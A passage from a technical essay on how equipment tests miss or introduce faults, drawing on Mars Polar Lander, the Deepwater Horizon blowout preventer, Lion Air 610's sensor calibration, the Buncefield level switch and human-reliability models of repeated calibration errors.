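A test with the right stimulus still misses a fault if another part of the setup prevents the tester from seeing the response. This happened before the loss of Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land on 3 December 1999 and never made contact after its descent. The lander had sensors that detected when its legs touched the ground, so that its computer could switch off the descent engines. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) explains that the unfolding of the legs could jolt these sensors into giving a false signal while the craft was still in the air. Such signals are common in sensors on moving parts, but the software requirements did not include clearing them before the computer used the sensors to detect landing.

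Engineers could have discovered this fault when they tested the lander system on the ground. Because of a design error, the touchdown sensors were miswired during the test, and the false signals went unnoticed. Correcting the wiring later made the sensors work, but the engineers did not repeat the test, so its result remained invalid.

The sensors, though part of the lander, also count as part of the test setup, because the test could reveal the dangerous software fault only if they passed on their false signals. A tester who sees no unwanted signal cannot tell from that alone whether the sensor is disconnected. Pressing on each leg and checking that the computer registered the contact would have shown whether the sensors could report a signal.

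A premature engine shutdown is the most probable cause of the loss, but nobody has proved it, so the gap in the test is much better established than its effect on the mission. The lander could not communicate from shortly before it separated from its carrier until it landed, so there are no data from the descent. NASA's assessment team considered an early shutdown almost certain if the craft reached the final powered phase, but nobody knows whether it did. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) from JPL, which managed the mission, examines dozens of other possibilities, such as a parachute that failed to open or a landing site that the craft could not survive.

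The assessment team estimated that the project, which included a second spacecraft, was underfunded by at least 30 per cent. The team said the shortage led to cuts in analysis and testing because the launch date and scientific aims were fixed.

### The miswired solenoid on Deepwater Horizon

One of the faults in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer is harder to classify, because different tests missed it for different reasons. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed, should have sealed the well. Its last means of doing so was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and close the well. An automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the ram if the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic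 pressure.

The deadman had two redundant control pods, yellow and blue, each with two computers. Any one of the four computers could complete the sequence alone. In each pod, a solenoid valve with two coils, one for each computer, released the hydraulic fluid that closed the ram. Current in either coil alone created a magnetic field strong enough to lift an iron plunger and open the valve.

In the yellow pod, one coil of this valve had its wires reversed. The pull on an iron plunger depends roughly on the square of the total magnetic field:

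pull ∝ (B₁ + B₂)²

where B₁ and B₂ are the fields of the two coils. Reversing a coil changes the sign of its field. On its own, the reversed coil works perfectly, because (−B)² is the same as B². But when both coils receive current, the total is (B − B)² = 0, and a spring keeps the valve shut.

| Coils with current | Correct wiring | One coil reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First coil only | Opens | Opens |
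| Second coil only | Opens | Opens |
| Both coils | Opens | Stays shut |

At Fermi 2, staff had to trigger each path alone to find a broken one. In this valve, the fault shows only when both coils are tested together, so even a careful technician who tests each coil alone will miss it. The deadman also used both coils together, since both computers sent their commands at the same time.

#### Tests before the accident

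The equipment's maker, Cameron, and the rig's owner, Transocean, each had instructions to energise both coils together when testing rebuilt solenoid valves. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had done this with the miswired valve. Transocean's emails suggest that staff had rebuilt the valve on the rig.

The crew regularly tested the blind shear ram, but they closed it through a low-pressure circuit with a different solenoid valve. The tests did not cover the high-pressure emergency circuit. This kind of gap between partial tests is easy to overlook because the ram visibly closed every time.

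The *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), which the consulting firm Engineering Services wrote for the board, found no evidence that anyone had tested the deadman before lowering the blowout preventer at Macondo. Such a test might not have revealed a fault because, as with the parallel paths at Fermi 2, the sequence would have succeeded even if only one of the four computers could complete it. The rig's own control system offered no way to test the computers separately. Testing also drained batteries that the crew could not recharge, which discouraged it.

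The blue pod had a different fault. Defects in its wiring made one computer behave as if the rig had already lost power and communications. The computer therefore connected a 27-volt battery to the pressure sensors too early, and the battery slowly ran down. The two pods did not have a common-mode fault, but a test of the whole deadman could have missed a fault in either pod if the other pod worked.

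The order of steps in a test could also hide the wiring fault. According to Engineering Services, the blue pod would respond correctly if a tester cut the power before the hydraulic pressure, but if the tester reduced the pressure first, the sequence would start at once, while the power was still on, and reveal the fault. In the board's report, the premature start happens when the power is cut first, but that does not fit the mechanism that both reports describe.

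The reversed coil may have escaped notice in daily use too. Another valve in the yellow pod, which the crew used to adjust the pressure on a different seal, was miswired in the same way, yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no mention of problems in the daily drilling reports. Engineering Services deliberately miswired a similar valve and powered it with pulses like those of the real system. If the two coils were out of step by more than a quarter of a second, the valve could open briefly. The crew might therefore have made the other valve work by pressing its button repeatedly.

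#### Tests after the accident

Investigators then had trouble finding out what the valve did because they misunderstood the portable test units they used to send current to the coils. Some units had a switch with the positions "Single" and "A+B". These energised only one coil at a time, although Det Norske Veritas, the firm in charge of the examination, believed they could energise both. The units without the switch seemed to energise one coil but always energised both.

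The table follows the original valve through the main tests.

| Test | Coils with current | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On a ship's deck, May 2010 | Probably both, although the tester recorded each computer separately | Stayed shut |
| Laboratory tests in the first examination, 2010–2011 | One at a time | Opened |
| Deadman sequence in the first examination, March 2011 | Both at first, then one as a battery failed | Opened late, then normally in later runs |
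| Cold laboratory tests in the second examination, 2011 | Each alone, then both | Opened with one, stayed shut with both |

Earlier investigation reports stated that the valve had opened with both coils energised. In the second examination, technicians took the valve apart, found the reversed wires, and then measured what each test unit did. These findings explained all but one of the test-unit results. The test units had no defect, but the people using them misunderstood what the units did, which had the same effect as a defect.

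The deadman runs were misleading for another reason. With the original valve in place, the system completed its sequence three times, though the first run was delayed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that a 9-volt battery powering one of the yellow pod's computers died during the first run. This left the other coil unopposed, and the valve opened. None of the four mechanisms quite covers this case. The test used the real sequence and both computers, but the valve passed because a second fault cancelled the first, so replacing the dead battery would have made the valve fail again.

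The battery itself had seemed sound in a test that drew too little current. In the first examination, investigators connected it to a 20-ohm resistor, and it held 7.6 volts. The resistor drew only about 0.4 amperes, but the deadman sequence needs 5.5 to 7. The battery failed in the second examination, when investigators used a 1.6-ohm resistor to draw a current closer to what the sequence needs.

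The four mechanisms therefore describe how a particular test misses a particular fault. They cannot be used to classify faults, because different tests can miss the same fault for different reasons. The weekly test missed the reversed coil because it used another circuit. A test of each coil alone would also have missed it, because a real demand energises both together. Correcting one of these weaknesses gives an engineer no assurance about the others.

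#### Did the fault matter on the day?

Investigators disagree about what the deadman did on 20 April. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the yellow pod most likely closed the ram within minutes of the explosion. In its account, the weak 9-volt battery could not run its computer in the cold water at the seabed, so only one coil received current and the miswired valve opened. The ram then failed to seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades.

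This contradicts earlier theories, although the board says it cannot rule all of them out. Transocean argued that the blue pod had completed the sequence and that its 27-volt battery ran down afterwards. The board holds instead that the battery was already flat. The ram may also have first closed two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered a separate emergency system. Video supports the activation on 22 April, but does not show whether the ram had already closed.

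The board's explanation depends on the state of one battery on the day of the accident, which investigators had to infer from later tests. Engineering Services calculated that the battery should still have had 91 per cent of its useful life left after the first examination's deadman runs and the later load tests, so its failure suggests an unexplained defect. If the battery had already been too weak in April, one might also expect the valve to have opened when the yellow pod was tested on deck in May 2010, but the pod failed to complete the deadman sequence. Warmer air and a period of rest both improve the performance of such batteries and could have restored some of its power before that test.

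If the battery was still working on 20 April, the two coils would have opposed each other. Engineering Services thinks the valve might then have opened in short pulses, perhaps enough to dent the pipe, but considers this less likely. On the board's account, the reversed coil did no harm that day only because a battery had also failed. The board's modelling indicates that even with a correctly wired valve, the ram could not have cut the off-centre pipe and sealed the well.

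## Tests that create the fault

The reversed coil on the Deepwater Horizon was in the valve before anyone tested it, but testing can also introduce a fault into working equipment. The tester may adjust the equipment to match a wrong reference, leave it in a state meant only for the test, or damage it. Staff usually repeat the same steps on each redundant channel, so a mistake easily ends up in all of them.

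### Adjusting to a wrong reference

If the reference in a calibration is wrong, the technician's adjustment makes a correct device wrong. Suppose that a test gauge has a scaling error, so that at a true pressure p it shows

p_shown = s·p

A technician who wants a valve to open at pressure P adjusts it until the gauge shows P at the moment of opening. The valve then really opens at

p = P/s

If a technician sets a valve to 80 bar with a gauge that reads 5% high, the valve opens at about 76 bar. If the gauge reads 5% low, the valve opens at about 84 bar. In both cases, a second test with the same gauge will show exactly 80 bar, because the same error affects both the setting and the test. Every valve the technician sets with this gauge is wrong by the same proportion.

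This happened to the steam generator safety valves mentioned earlier, which staff set too low until new test equipment revealed that the old equipment used the wrong scaling factor. NEA does not give the size of the error. A valve that opens too early still protects against overpressure, though it may release steam when it should stay shut, while one that opens too late may not protect at all. The direction of the error depends only on s, so it was by chance that this plant's error fell on the safer side. NEA also describes relief valves that staff set too high because their test equipment and method were inadequate.

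When staff first use a faulty gauge, valves that were set correctly all seem to be wrong in the same direction and by the same proportion. This is the only warning, because once staff have adjusted the valves, later tests show nothing unusual. The warning is easy to miss if the gauge drifts slowly, because the technician then makes only a small correction each time.

Even with an accurate instrument, staff can set a switch wrongly if they use the wrong target value. At another plant, someone miscalculated the theoretical calibration signal for two level limit switches. Staff used that signal to set both switches, and neither triggered at the right water level. NEA classes the event as a complete failure of the pair. Nobody had checked the calibration instrument after the work, and the plant later changed its test procedures so that staff would notice a wrong indication.

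NEA does not describe the mistake in the calculation, but an engineer could easily make one by using the wrong density in the formula Δp = ρgh. Two metres of cold water give a pressure difference of 19.6 kilopascals. Water at about 290°C has only three-quarters of the density and gives 14.5. If the engineer uses the cold density for a hot vessel, a high-level switch meant to act at 2 metres will act at 2.7. A technician with a perfect instrument will apply 19.6 kilopascals, see the switch respond, and record a pass for each channel.

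The plant's own instruments can also mislead testers. In one case from NEA's study, the flow meters of three emergency feedwater pumps had orifices that were too small. For 13 years, nobody noticed that the orifices restricted the flow and that the meters showed twice its real value. The flow through such a meter is roughly proportional to A√Δp, where A is the area of the orifice and Δp is the pressure drop across it, so if the real area is half the assumed one, the meter shows twice the true flow. This fault came from the design and not from a test, but anyone who used these meters to test the pumps would have seen an apparently ample flow.

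### The angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air 610

An accurate instrument can also give a wrong reference if someone has left it in the wrong mode. This may have contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing everyone on board. The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, their readings differed by a constant 21 degrees or so throughout the flight, and by the same amount on the flight before.

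On 26 October the captain's display wrongly showed speed and altitude warnings. Bellamy (2019) reports that this led staff to replace the left sensor with one repaired by Xtra Aerospace, a Florida firm. The firm had received the sensor for maintenance in 2017, according to Arkansas Online (2019), and staff installed it the day before the crash.

Such a sensor has a vane outside the aircraft that turns with the airflow. Inside, two resolvers convert the vane's position into electrical signals. Each resolver should give 45 degrees when the vane is at zero. To calibrate the sensor, a technician locks the vane at zero and turns each resolver until an angle indicator shows 45 degrees.

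Xtra Aerospace used an indicator with a switch that the model named in the maintenance manual did not have. In the "absolute" position it shows the true angle. When the user moves the switch to "relative", the indicator takes the present angle r as its new zero and from then on shows

shown angle = true angle − r

A technician who turns a resolver until the display shows 45 degrees has actually set it to 45 + r degrees. The second resolver receives the same error.

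In December 2018, American investigators and the manufacturers tried this at the repair shop with an arbitrary offset of 25 degrees. They calibrated a new sensor by the manual with the indicator in relative mode. The display showed about 100 degrees at both ends of the vane's travel, as it should. They saw that both resolvers were wrong by 25 degrees over the whole range only when they moved the switch back to absolute. Neither the calibration nor the tests required before the sensor's return to service would have revealed the error. They got the same result when they repeated the demonstration at the sensor manufacturer's facility in February 2019. The size of the error is essentially random, because it depends on the resolver's position when the user moves the switch.

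The demonstrations prove that the mechanism works, but not that a technician made this mistake with the accident sensor. KNKT describes this only as a possibility.

The manual allowed equivalent substitutes for the indicator it named. Xtra Aerospace's engineers wrote a report to justify the substitution, and the local Federal Aviation Administration office accepted it. The firm's rules required a substitute to be at least as accurate as the recommended indicator, but a substitute can meet that requirement and still allow user errors that the recommended indicator does not.

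Inside the sensor, this would be a common-mode fault. The two resolvers agree, so comparing them would not reveal it. The aircraft's two sensors disagreed, and comparing them would have shown that one was wrong. However, MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down, took data only from the faulty sensor, according to KNKT's summary of the investigation, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). During the flight, MCAS gave at least 26 nose-down commands, and the pilots countered with at least 34 nose-up inputs before they lost control.

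A test on the aircraft could have caught the error. Investigators fitted a sensor with a known error of about 33 degrees to a similar aircraft and followed an installation test from the maintenance manual. When they lined up the vane with its alignment pin, the aircraft's computer showed −31.9 degrees, although the manual allowed only 5 degrees either side of zero. The pin provided a reference independent of the repair shop's indicator.

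### The unlocked lever at Buncefield

A tester can also leave a working channel disabled after a correct test, as happened at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites, published the most detailed public account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011.

At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. The tank had two safeguards against overflow. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and had alarms at three heights. Above these, an independent high-level switch should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

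The gauge stuck at 03:05. The displayed level stayed below all three alarm levels while the real level kept rising, so the supervisors, who habitually relied on the alarms, had no warning. The high-level switch did not operate either. By 05:37 petrol was running out of the vents in the roof. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, and members of the public and tanker drivers raised the alarm. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

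The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and at other times called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody found the cause. Staff did not record all these faults, but each one was visible on the screen, whereas there was no sign of the fault in the switch.

The switch had a weight hanging from it inside the tank. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift the weight, which would raise a magnet and operate an electrical contact. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had added a lever on the outside so that a tester could raise the magnet by hand instead of overfilling the tank.

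| Lever position | Purpose | What happens if the fuel rises too high |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Normal operation | Alarm and shutdown |
| Raised | Test of a high-level switch | The alarm is already on |
| Lowered | Test of a low-level switch | Nothing |

TAV sold the same switch for detecting low levels, and only that use needed the lowered position. On Tank 912 the lowered position served no purpose and was dangerous, because the magnet could not rise far enough to reach the contact, however high the lid pushed the weight. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without the padlock, a tester could leave the lever down, or the lever could fall by itself.

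Motherwell fitted the switch on 1 July 2004 without the padlock. Its staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering. None of the depot's own staff knew that it had to be refitted after a test. The regulators concluded that the lever remained unsecured after the periodic tests, either already down or free to fall.

Yet the switch could pass every test. The tester has to raise the lever to perform one, which moves it out of the position that disables the switch, so the alarm sounds wherever the lever was before. In the Texas City alarm described earlier, the float stayed defective while technicians pushed it up with a rod, whereas the tester at Buncefield removed the fault during the test and could bring it back by letting go of the lever. A tester could have seen the problem by looking at the lever afterwards, but had a reason to look only if they knew what the padlock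 was for.

An earlier version of the switch was harder to leave in the wrong position. *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches*, a Health and Safety Executive checklist for users, describes both designs. On switches made until December 1996, the tester moved a small plate and afterwards turned it back into a slot in the body of the switch. The slot helped to hold the plate in place even without a lock. Later switches had the lever, which stayed horizontal only if the lock was fitted. The lock had been an extra precaution but was now essential, and the COMAH Competent Authority criticises TAV for not telling users and suppliers.

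The same misunderstanding could disable switches at any site that used them. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in July 2006, warned that a switch without its lock could be inoperative even though it seemed to work normally when tested. Because the switches were used in Britain and elsewhere, the regulator alerted industry bodies across Britain, Europe, the United States and Canada. It told operators to check at once whether they had the switches and whether the locks were in place. In 2010 it extended the warning to some models with a different type of contact. The alert does not give the number of unlocked switches, so it does not show how common the fault was.

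TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. In 2010 a court fined TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each for safety offences. Total, which managed the site, and the site's operating company received fines of just over £4 million between them for safety and pollution offences.

Nuclear plants have had similar events. At one, the valves of some fuel transfer pumps were in the wrong position after a test, so the pumps could not refill the day tanks, the small tanks that feed the emergency diesel generators. A diesel can still start and run on the fuel already in its tank, so a short test run might well succeed. At another plant, staff left one of four level transmitters in the wrong operating mode. A technician who forgets a step may do so on only one channel, but if the procedure omits the step, even careful technicians will leave every channel in the wrong state.

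### Procedures that disable or damage equipment

Emergency diesel generators must start automatically to supply a nuclear plant's safety systems when the outside grid fails. In two of the events that NEA classes as complete common-cause failures, a test procedure prevented the automatic start. During a test of a separate, turbine-driven source of emergency power at one plant, an error in the procedure disabled the automatic start of all the diesels. The staff knew the plant well and quickly noticed. At another plant, a test procedure wrongly included a step to lock the automatic start of both diesels. The error remained because the plant did not properly track changes to its procedures.

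In these events, staff disabled the diesels by following the instructions. Following them more carefully would only have made the lockout more certain. The turbine event was also hard to detect from the test result, because testers judge a turbine-driven supply by what the turbine does. NEA concludes that a test of one system can cause problems in another. A separate pump test procedure set the valves so that, for a short time, two pumps might both have failed to work on demand.

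Tests can also cause physical damage. Large diesels often start on compressed air, which a distributor sends to the cylinders in the right order to turn the engine. In one event, the test procedure required staff to apply air to the distributor while the engine was running. This damaged the distributor, and the diesels then failed to start. The remedy was to remove that requirement from the procedure.

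The damage may build up over several tests. At one plant, the test method discharged the batteries below the recommended level, which shortened their life. Testers can also leave material behind. During a routine inspection at another plant, staff found material from non-destructive examinations in the hydraulic system that inserts the control rods in an emergency. No component had failed, but earlier optical inspections had missed the material.

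### When another test adds risk

The reliability formula λτ/2 assumes that a test does no harm, so more frequent tests always improve the result. A more complete formula for a single channel is

PFD ≈ λτ/2 + d/τ + q

where d is the time for which each test takes the channel out of service, and q is the probability that the tester leaves it disabled afterwards. The last term does not depend on the interval τ. A channel left disabled stays so until the next test, when the tester has another chance to restore it properly or to disable it again.

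The table uses the earlier failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour and, for illustration only, a two-hour test and a q of 0.1 per cent. All entries are in thousandths.

| Test interval | Failures since the last test | Out of service for testing | Left disabled | Total PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Two months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| One month | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
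| One week | 0.2 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 13.1 |

The best test interval is √(2d/λ), about 1,400 hours or two months. Weekly tests are worse than yearly ones here, because the channel spends too much time in bypass. Changing the interval does not change the 0.1 per cent.

Damage that later tests do not reveal is worse, because it accumulates. If each test has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing such damage, the chance that the channel is damaged after ten years is about 1 per cent with yearly tests and about 11 per cent with monthly tests.

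With two channels, the effect of q depends on whether the tester's errors are independent. If they are, a 0.1 per cent chance in each channel gives one chance in a million that both are disabled. If a tester who makes the error in one channel always repeats it in the other, the chance is one in a thousand.

### Three calibrations by one technician

The standard treatment of repeated errors comes from a human reliability handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The figures below are from the 1980 draft. The final version followed in August 1983 (Minogue, *Research Information Letter No. 140*).

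A simple example in the handbook concerns two neighbouring valves that an operator has to open after maintenance. The system works if either is open. The chance of forgetting a valve is 1 in 100, so an analyst who treats the two as independent will put the chance of forgetting both at 1 in 10,000. But an operator who forgets one valve will almost certainly forget the one beside it as well. The correct calculation uses a conditional probability, the chance of the second error given the first:

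P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first) = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The naive estimate is too low by a factor of 100.

In one calibration example, a technician has to check three setpoints, the values at which a protective system acts. When setting up the test equipment, the technician may make a mistake, for example by choosing the wrong resistance or the wrong scale. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a wrong setup at 1 in 100. A wrong setup makes all three setpoints appear to need adjustment, even if they were correct, which gives the technician a chance to notice the mistake.

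The technician adjusts the first one without suspicion, since setpoints do drift. When the second also seems wrong, the technician becomes suspicious in nine cases out of ten, checks the setup and discovers the mistake. In the remaining case the technician adjusts the second setpoint and, having accepted two corrections, also accepts the third. The chance that all three end up wrong is

0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001

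If the three calibrations were independent, with a 1 per cent chance of error in each, the probability of getting all three wrong would be 0.01³, or one in a million. But the technician uses one setup for all three, so the errors are not independent. Adding channels would not help in this model, because a technician who has not become suspicious by the third setpoint will adjust a fourth or a tenth in the same way, and the probability stays at one in a thousand.

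Swain and Guttmann then refine the event tree by separating small errors from large ones, and they assume that each kind makes up half of the wrong setups. A small error calls for an adjustment that a technician would expect to make now and then. A large one is unusual and more likely to make the technician suspicious.

| Step | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| Setup is wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 |
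| The error is of this size | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Technician adjusts the first setpoint without suspicion | 1 | 0.1 |
| Technician then adjusts the second | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Technician then adjusts the third | 1 | 1 |
| All three setpoints wrong | 5×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁶ |

The total probability is about 5×10⁻⁴, or 500 times the estimate for independent errors. Small errors account for 99 per cent of it, and a large error in all three setpoints has a probability of only 5×10⁻⁶. The effect of a small error depends on the margin between the setpoint and the point of real danger, so the total overstates the chance of losing the protective function.

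This low figure assumes that a large adjustment would surprise the technician. But a device may need a large adjustment anyway after a repair or replacement, as the resolvers in the Lion Air sensor would have after the repair shop moved them out of position. If large errors aroused no suspicion, the probability in the last column would rise from five in a million to 0.01 × 0.5, or five in a thousand.

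Swain and Guttmann also assumed in the tree that a suspicious technician who checks the setup will find the mistake. They considered the possibility that the technician would miss it, but judged this too unlikely to matter. That is reasonable if the mistake is a switch in the wrong position, which is easy to see. A wrong scaling factor inside the equipment, as with the steam generator valves, is much harder to find, and a technician who checked every connection and scale could still conclude that the valves had drifted.

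For tasks where the link between the errors is less clear, the handbook gives five levels of dependence. In the formulas, p is the probability of an error in a task on its own. The last column applies the formulas to three tasks with p = 1%, where each task depends only on the one before.

| Dependence | Chance of an error after an error | With p = 1% | Errors in all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
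| Zero | p | 1% | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 3.5×10⁻⁵ |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 2.3×10⁻⁴ |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 2.6×10⁻³ |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.0×10⁻² |

Even low dependence makes a triple error 35 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. The detailed calibration tree gives 5×10⁻⁴, which is between the values for moderate and high dependence.

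These numbers are judgements, not measurements. Swain and Guttmann chose the formulas so that the chance of a repeated error would be about 5, 15 or 50 per cent when p is small, because these values gave believable results. For the calibration example, they instead used their direct estimate of the technician's suspicion, which they trusted more. They also say that many of the handbook's error probabilities rest on their own experience or on data from loosely related tasks. If the chance of adjusting the second setpoint without suspicion were 50 per cent instead of 10, the result of the simple tree would be five times higher. The comparison with independent errors is more reliable than any single figure, because only an extremely alert technician could reduce a chance of one in a thousand to one in a million.

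According to the handbook, errors of logic or interpretation are also much more likely to recur than other errors. A person who reads an ambiguous instruction one way will probably read it the same way next time. A technician who forgets to lock one lever may remember the next, particularly on another day, but one who believes the padlock is only there to prevent tampering will leave it off every tank.

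## Telling a procedure fault from a component fault

When several channels have the same fault, investigators have to decide what to change. The plant can replace a worn-out part, but a new part will not help if the calibration sheet is wrong, because staff will set it from the same sheet. Engineers have standard definitions and codes for distinguishing procedure faults from component faults. These work well for a wrong calibration value, but are less definite when a part ages and a poor test fails to detect it.

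### Random and systematic failures

The standard IEC 61508 divides all failures of safety-related systems into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Ladkin (2018) quotes the definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. A random hardware failure occurs "at a random time" and results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or another relevant factor can eliminate it.

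According to two notes to the definition, repairing the equipment without modifying anything usually leaves the cause of a systematic failure in place, and an engineer can produce such a failure by simulating its cause. American investigators did this when they calibrated a new angle-of-attack sensor with the indicator in the wrong mode.

A systematic failure can still happen at an unpredictable time. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) describes two ways this occurs. A system may contain an error that has no effect until an outside event triggers it, so the timing is as random as the event. Or a design error may leave a part too weak for its load, so that the part fails from fatigue. The second case shows that random and systematic failures overlap, because the part degrades and fails at a random time, but only a stronger design will stop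 the next one from failing.

Human error is another borderline case. IEC 61508 lists it among the causes of systematic failures, but the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, counts errors in routine work as random if they come from inattention, stress or tiredness. If a tired technician once forgets the padlock on a level switch, the failure is therefore systematic under IEC 61508 and random under the IADC entry. A failure caused by misunderstanding what the padlock is for is systematic under both.

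IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, describes a systematic failure as one that comes from an existing fault and occurs consistently under particular conditions. The reversed coil on the Deepwater Horizon fits this description well because the valve stayed shut whenever both coils received equal current. The blog post *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* argues for the IEC 61508 wording because it is narrower.

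The IEC 61508 definitions date from 2010, and a third edition is nearly finished. Its second part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), adds requirements on common-cause failures. Voting on that part closed on 13 November 2026.

Faults caused by a test procedure are systematic, but so are many others. The upside-down switches on Genesis, for example, were a systematic fault that came from a drawing, not a test procedure. An investigator who has ruled out random hardware failure still has to determine whether the error was in the design or the procedure.

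### Three codes for each event

To tell a procedure fault from a component fault, coders for the international database of common-cause failures record the apparent cause of each event, the coupling factor that linked the components, and the corrective action the plant took to prevent a repeat. They then translate each code into a deficiency of design, procedures or human action. The table gives the main translations from NEA's study of testing.

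| Code | Design | Procedures | Human action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent cause | Design or manufacturing error; wear or another internal fault | Wrong or incomplete procedure | Staff error |
| Coupling factor | Shared hardware or system design | Shared test procedure or schedule; shared manufacturing defect | Shared staff |
| Corrective action | Design change, diversity or separation | Procedure controls; test and maintenance policies | Only by way of the coupling factor |

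If all three codes point to procedures, the root cause is "solely procedures". If two do, it is "predominantly procedures", with the third as a contributor. If all three differ, no cause predominates. Harsh surroundings can be a contributor but never the predominant cause, because a plant can do little about the weather and has to improve its design or procedures instead.

The coders' table has no column for component faults. Wear that affects parts in several channels falls under design deficiencies. A manufacturing error, such as a bad batch of transmitters, falls under design when it is the apparent cause but under procedures when it is the coupling factor.

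A plant replaced two level transmitters without updating the calibration procedure. The codes for individual events are confidential, so the table below gives four plausible codings for this one. P stands for procedures and H for human action.

| Apparent cause | Coupling factor | Corrective action | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate procedure (P) | Test procedure (P) | Procedure controls (P) | Solely procedures |
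| Staff error (H) | Test procedure (P) | Procedure controls (P) | Predominantly procedures |
| Staff error (H) | Shared staff (H) | Procedure controls (P) | Predominantly human action |
| Staff error (H) | Shared staff (H) | New working practices (H) | Solely human action |

The first row fits best if the technicians correctly followed an outdated document. A coder who puts more weight on the person who forgot to update it might choose the second row. The last two rows would fit if the document was right and the same crew misread it twice.

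The event's actual codes are confidential, but a later study narrows them down. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025) includes the event and lists procedures as the main influence on the staff's performance. The study selected only events with an operational coupling factor and an apparent cause of human action, maintenance or procedure, and none of them had a design change as the corrective action. The event's codes therefore cannot combine to give a root cause of design.

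The three codes are less independent than they look. When the corrective action is a change in working practices or a simple repair, coders take its translation from the coupling factor. They do the same for the apparent cause when it is "maintenance". A result of "solely procedures" can therefore reflect a single judgement counted three times.

When a database allows only one cause per event, coders must choose among several possible causes. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from an American coding manual in which a pump fails because the air around it is too humid. Maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly, and steam from a leaking pipe then filled the room. A coder could reasonably blame the humidity, the staff or the pipe. The American database usually records the cause that is easiest to identify, which here is the humidity, although the obvious remedy would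 be to seal the cabinet. Plants' own reports often give no root cause, because nobody found one or the analysis was not finished by the reporting deadline.

Coders can also be inconsistent within a single event. Wishart and colleagues found one event whose main record lists the cause as a manufacturing error, while the record for one of its three failed components lists age or wear. In another case, the main record lists an installation error and both component records list an inadequate procedure. The Nuclear Energy Agency cautions that root causes depend on the method of analysis, and that an event coded as "solely procedures" may also involve human performance or an organisation that did not support its workers.

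### Signs of a fault in the procedure

An investigator who doesn't yet know the cause can look for patterns in the errors. One is that all the channels are wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. If each channel is equally likely to drift up or down, the chance that n channels all drift the same way is

P = 2^(1−n)

If channels err independently and are equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that all of them err the same way is one in four for three channels and about one in 500 for ten, so agreement in direction means little in a small group. Ageing can also push every channel the same way, as when the springs of several relief valves slacken. Errors of similar size are better evidence of a procedure fault, because parts seldom age at exactly the same rate.

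The investigator can also group the errors by test instrument, crew, serial number and equipment age. If the errors differ between instruments or crews, the test setup is the likely source. If they cluster by serial number, a manufacturing defect is more likely, and if they grow with age, wear is more likely. This works only if the groups don't coincide. If one crew always tests the oldest equipment, for example, the errors will vary with both crew and age.

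Timing also helps, because wear usually changes a reading gradually, whereas a bad calibration changes it suddenly on the day of the work. A good technician records the reading both before and after any adjustment. Without the earlier reading, an investigator cannot tell whether the test created the fault or revealed an existing one. The international database includes a "time factor", which rates how close together the failures occurred, and a "shared cause factor", which rates the coder's confidence that they had the same cause. Coders class an event as a complete common-cause failure only if both are high.

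Finally, a fault may return after staff replace the part. The note in IEC 61508 suggests that a systematic failure would do this, but a returning fault doesn't prove that the procedure is wrong, because the new part may have the same design error or come from the same bad batch. A better test is to recalibrate the old part with a different reference instrument. If the error disappears, the part was sound.

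### Forty transmitters and two benches

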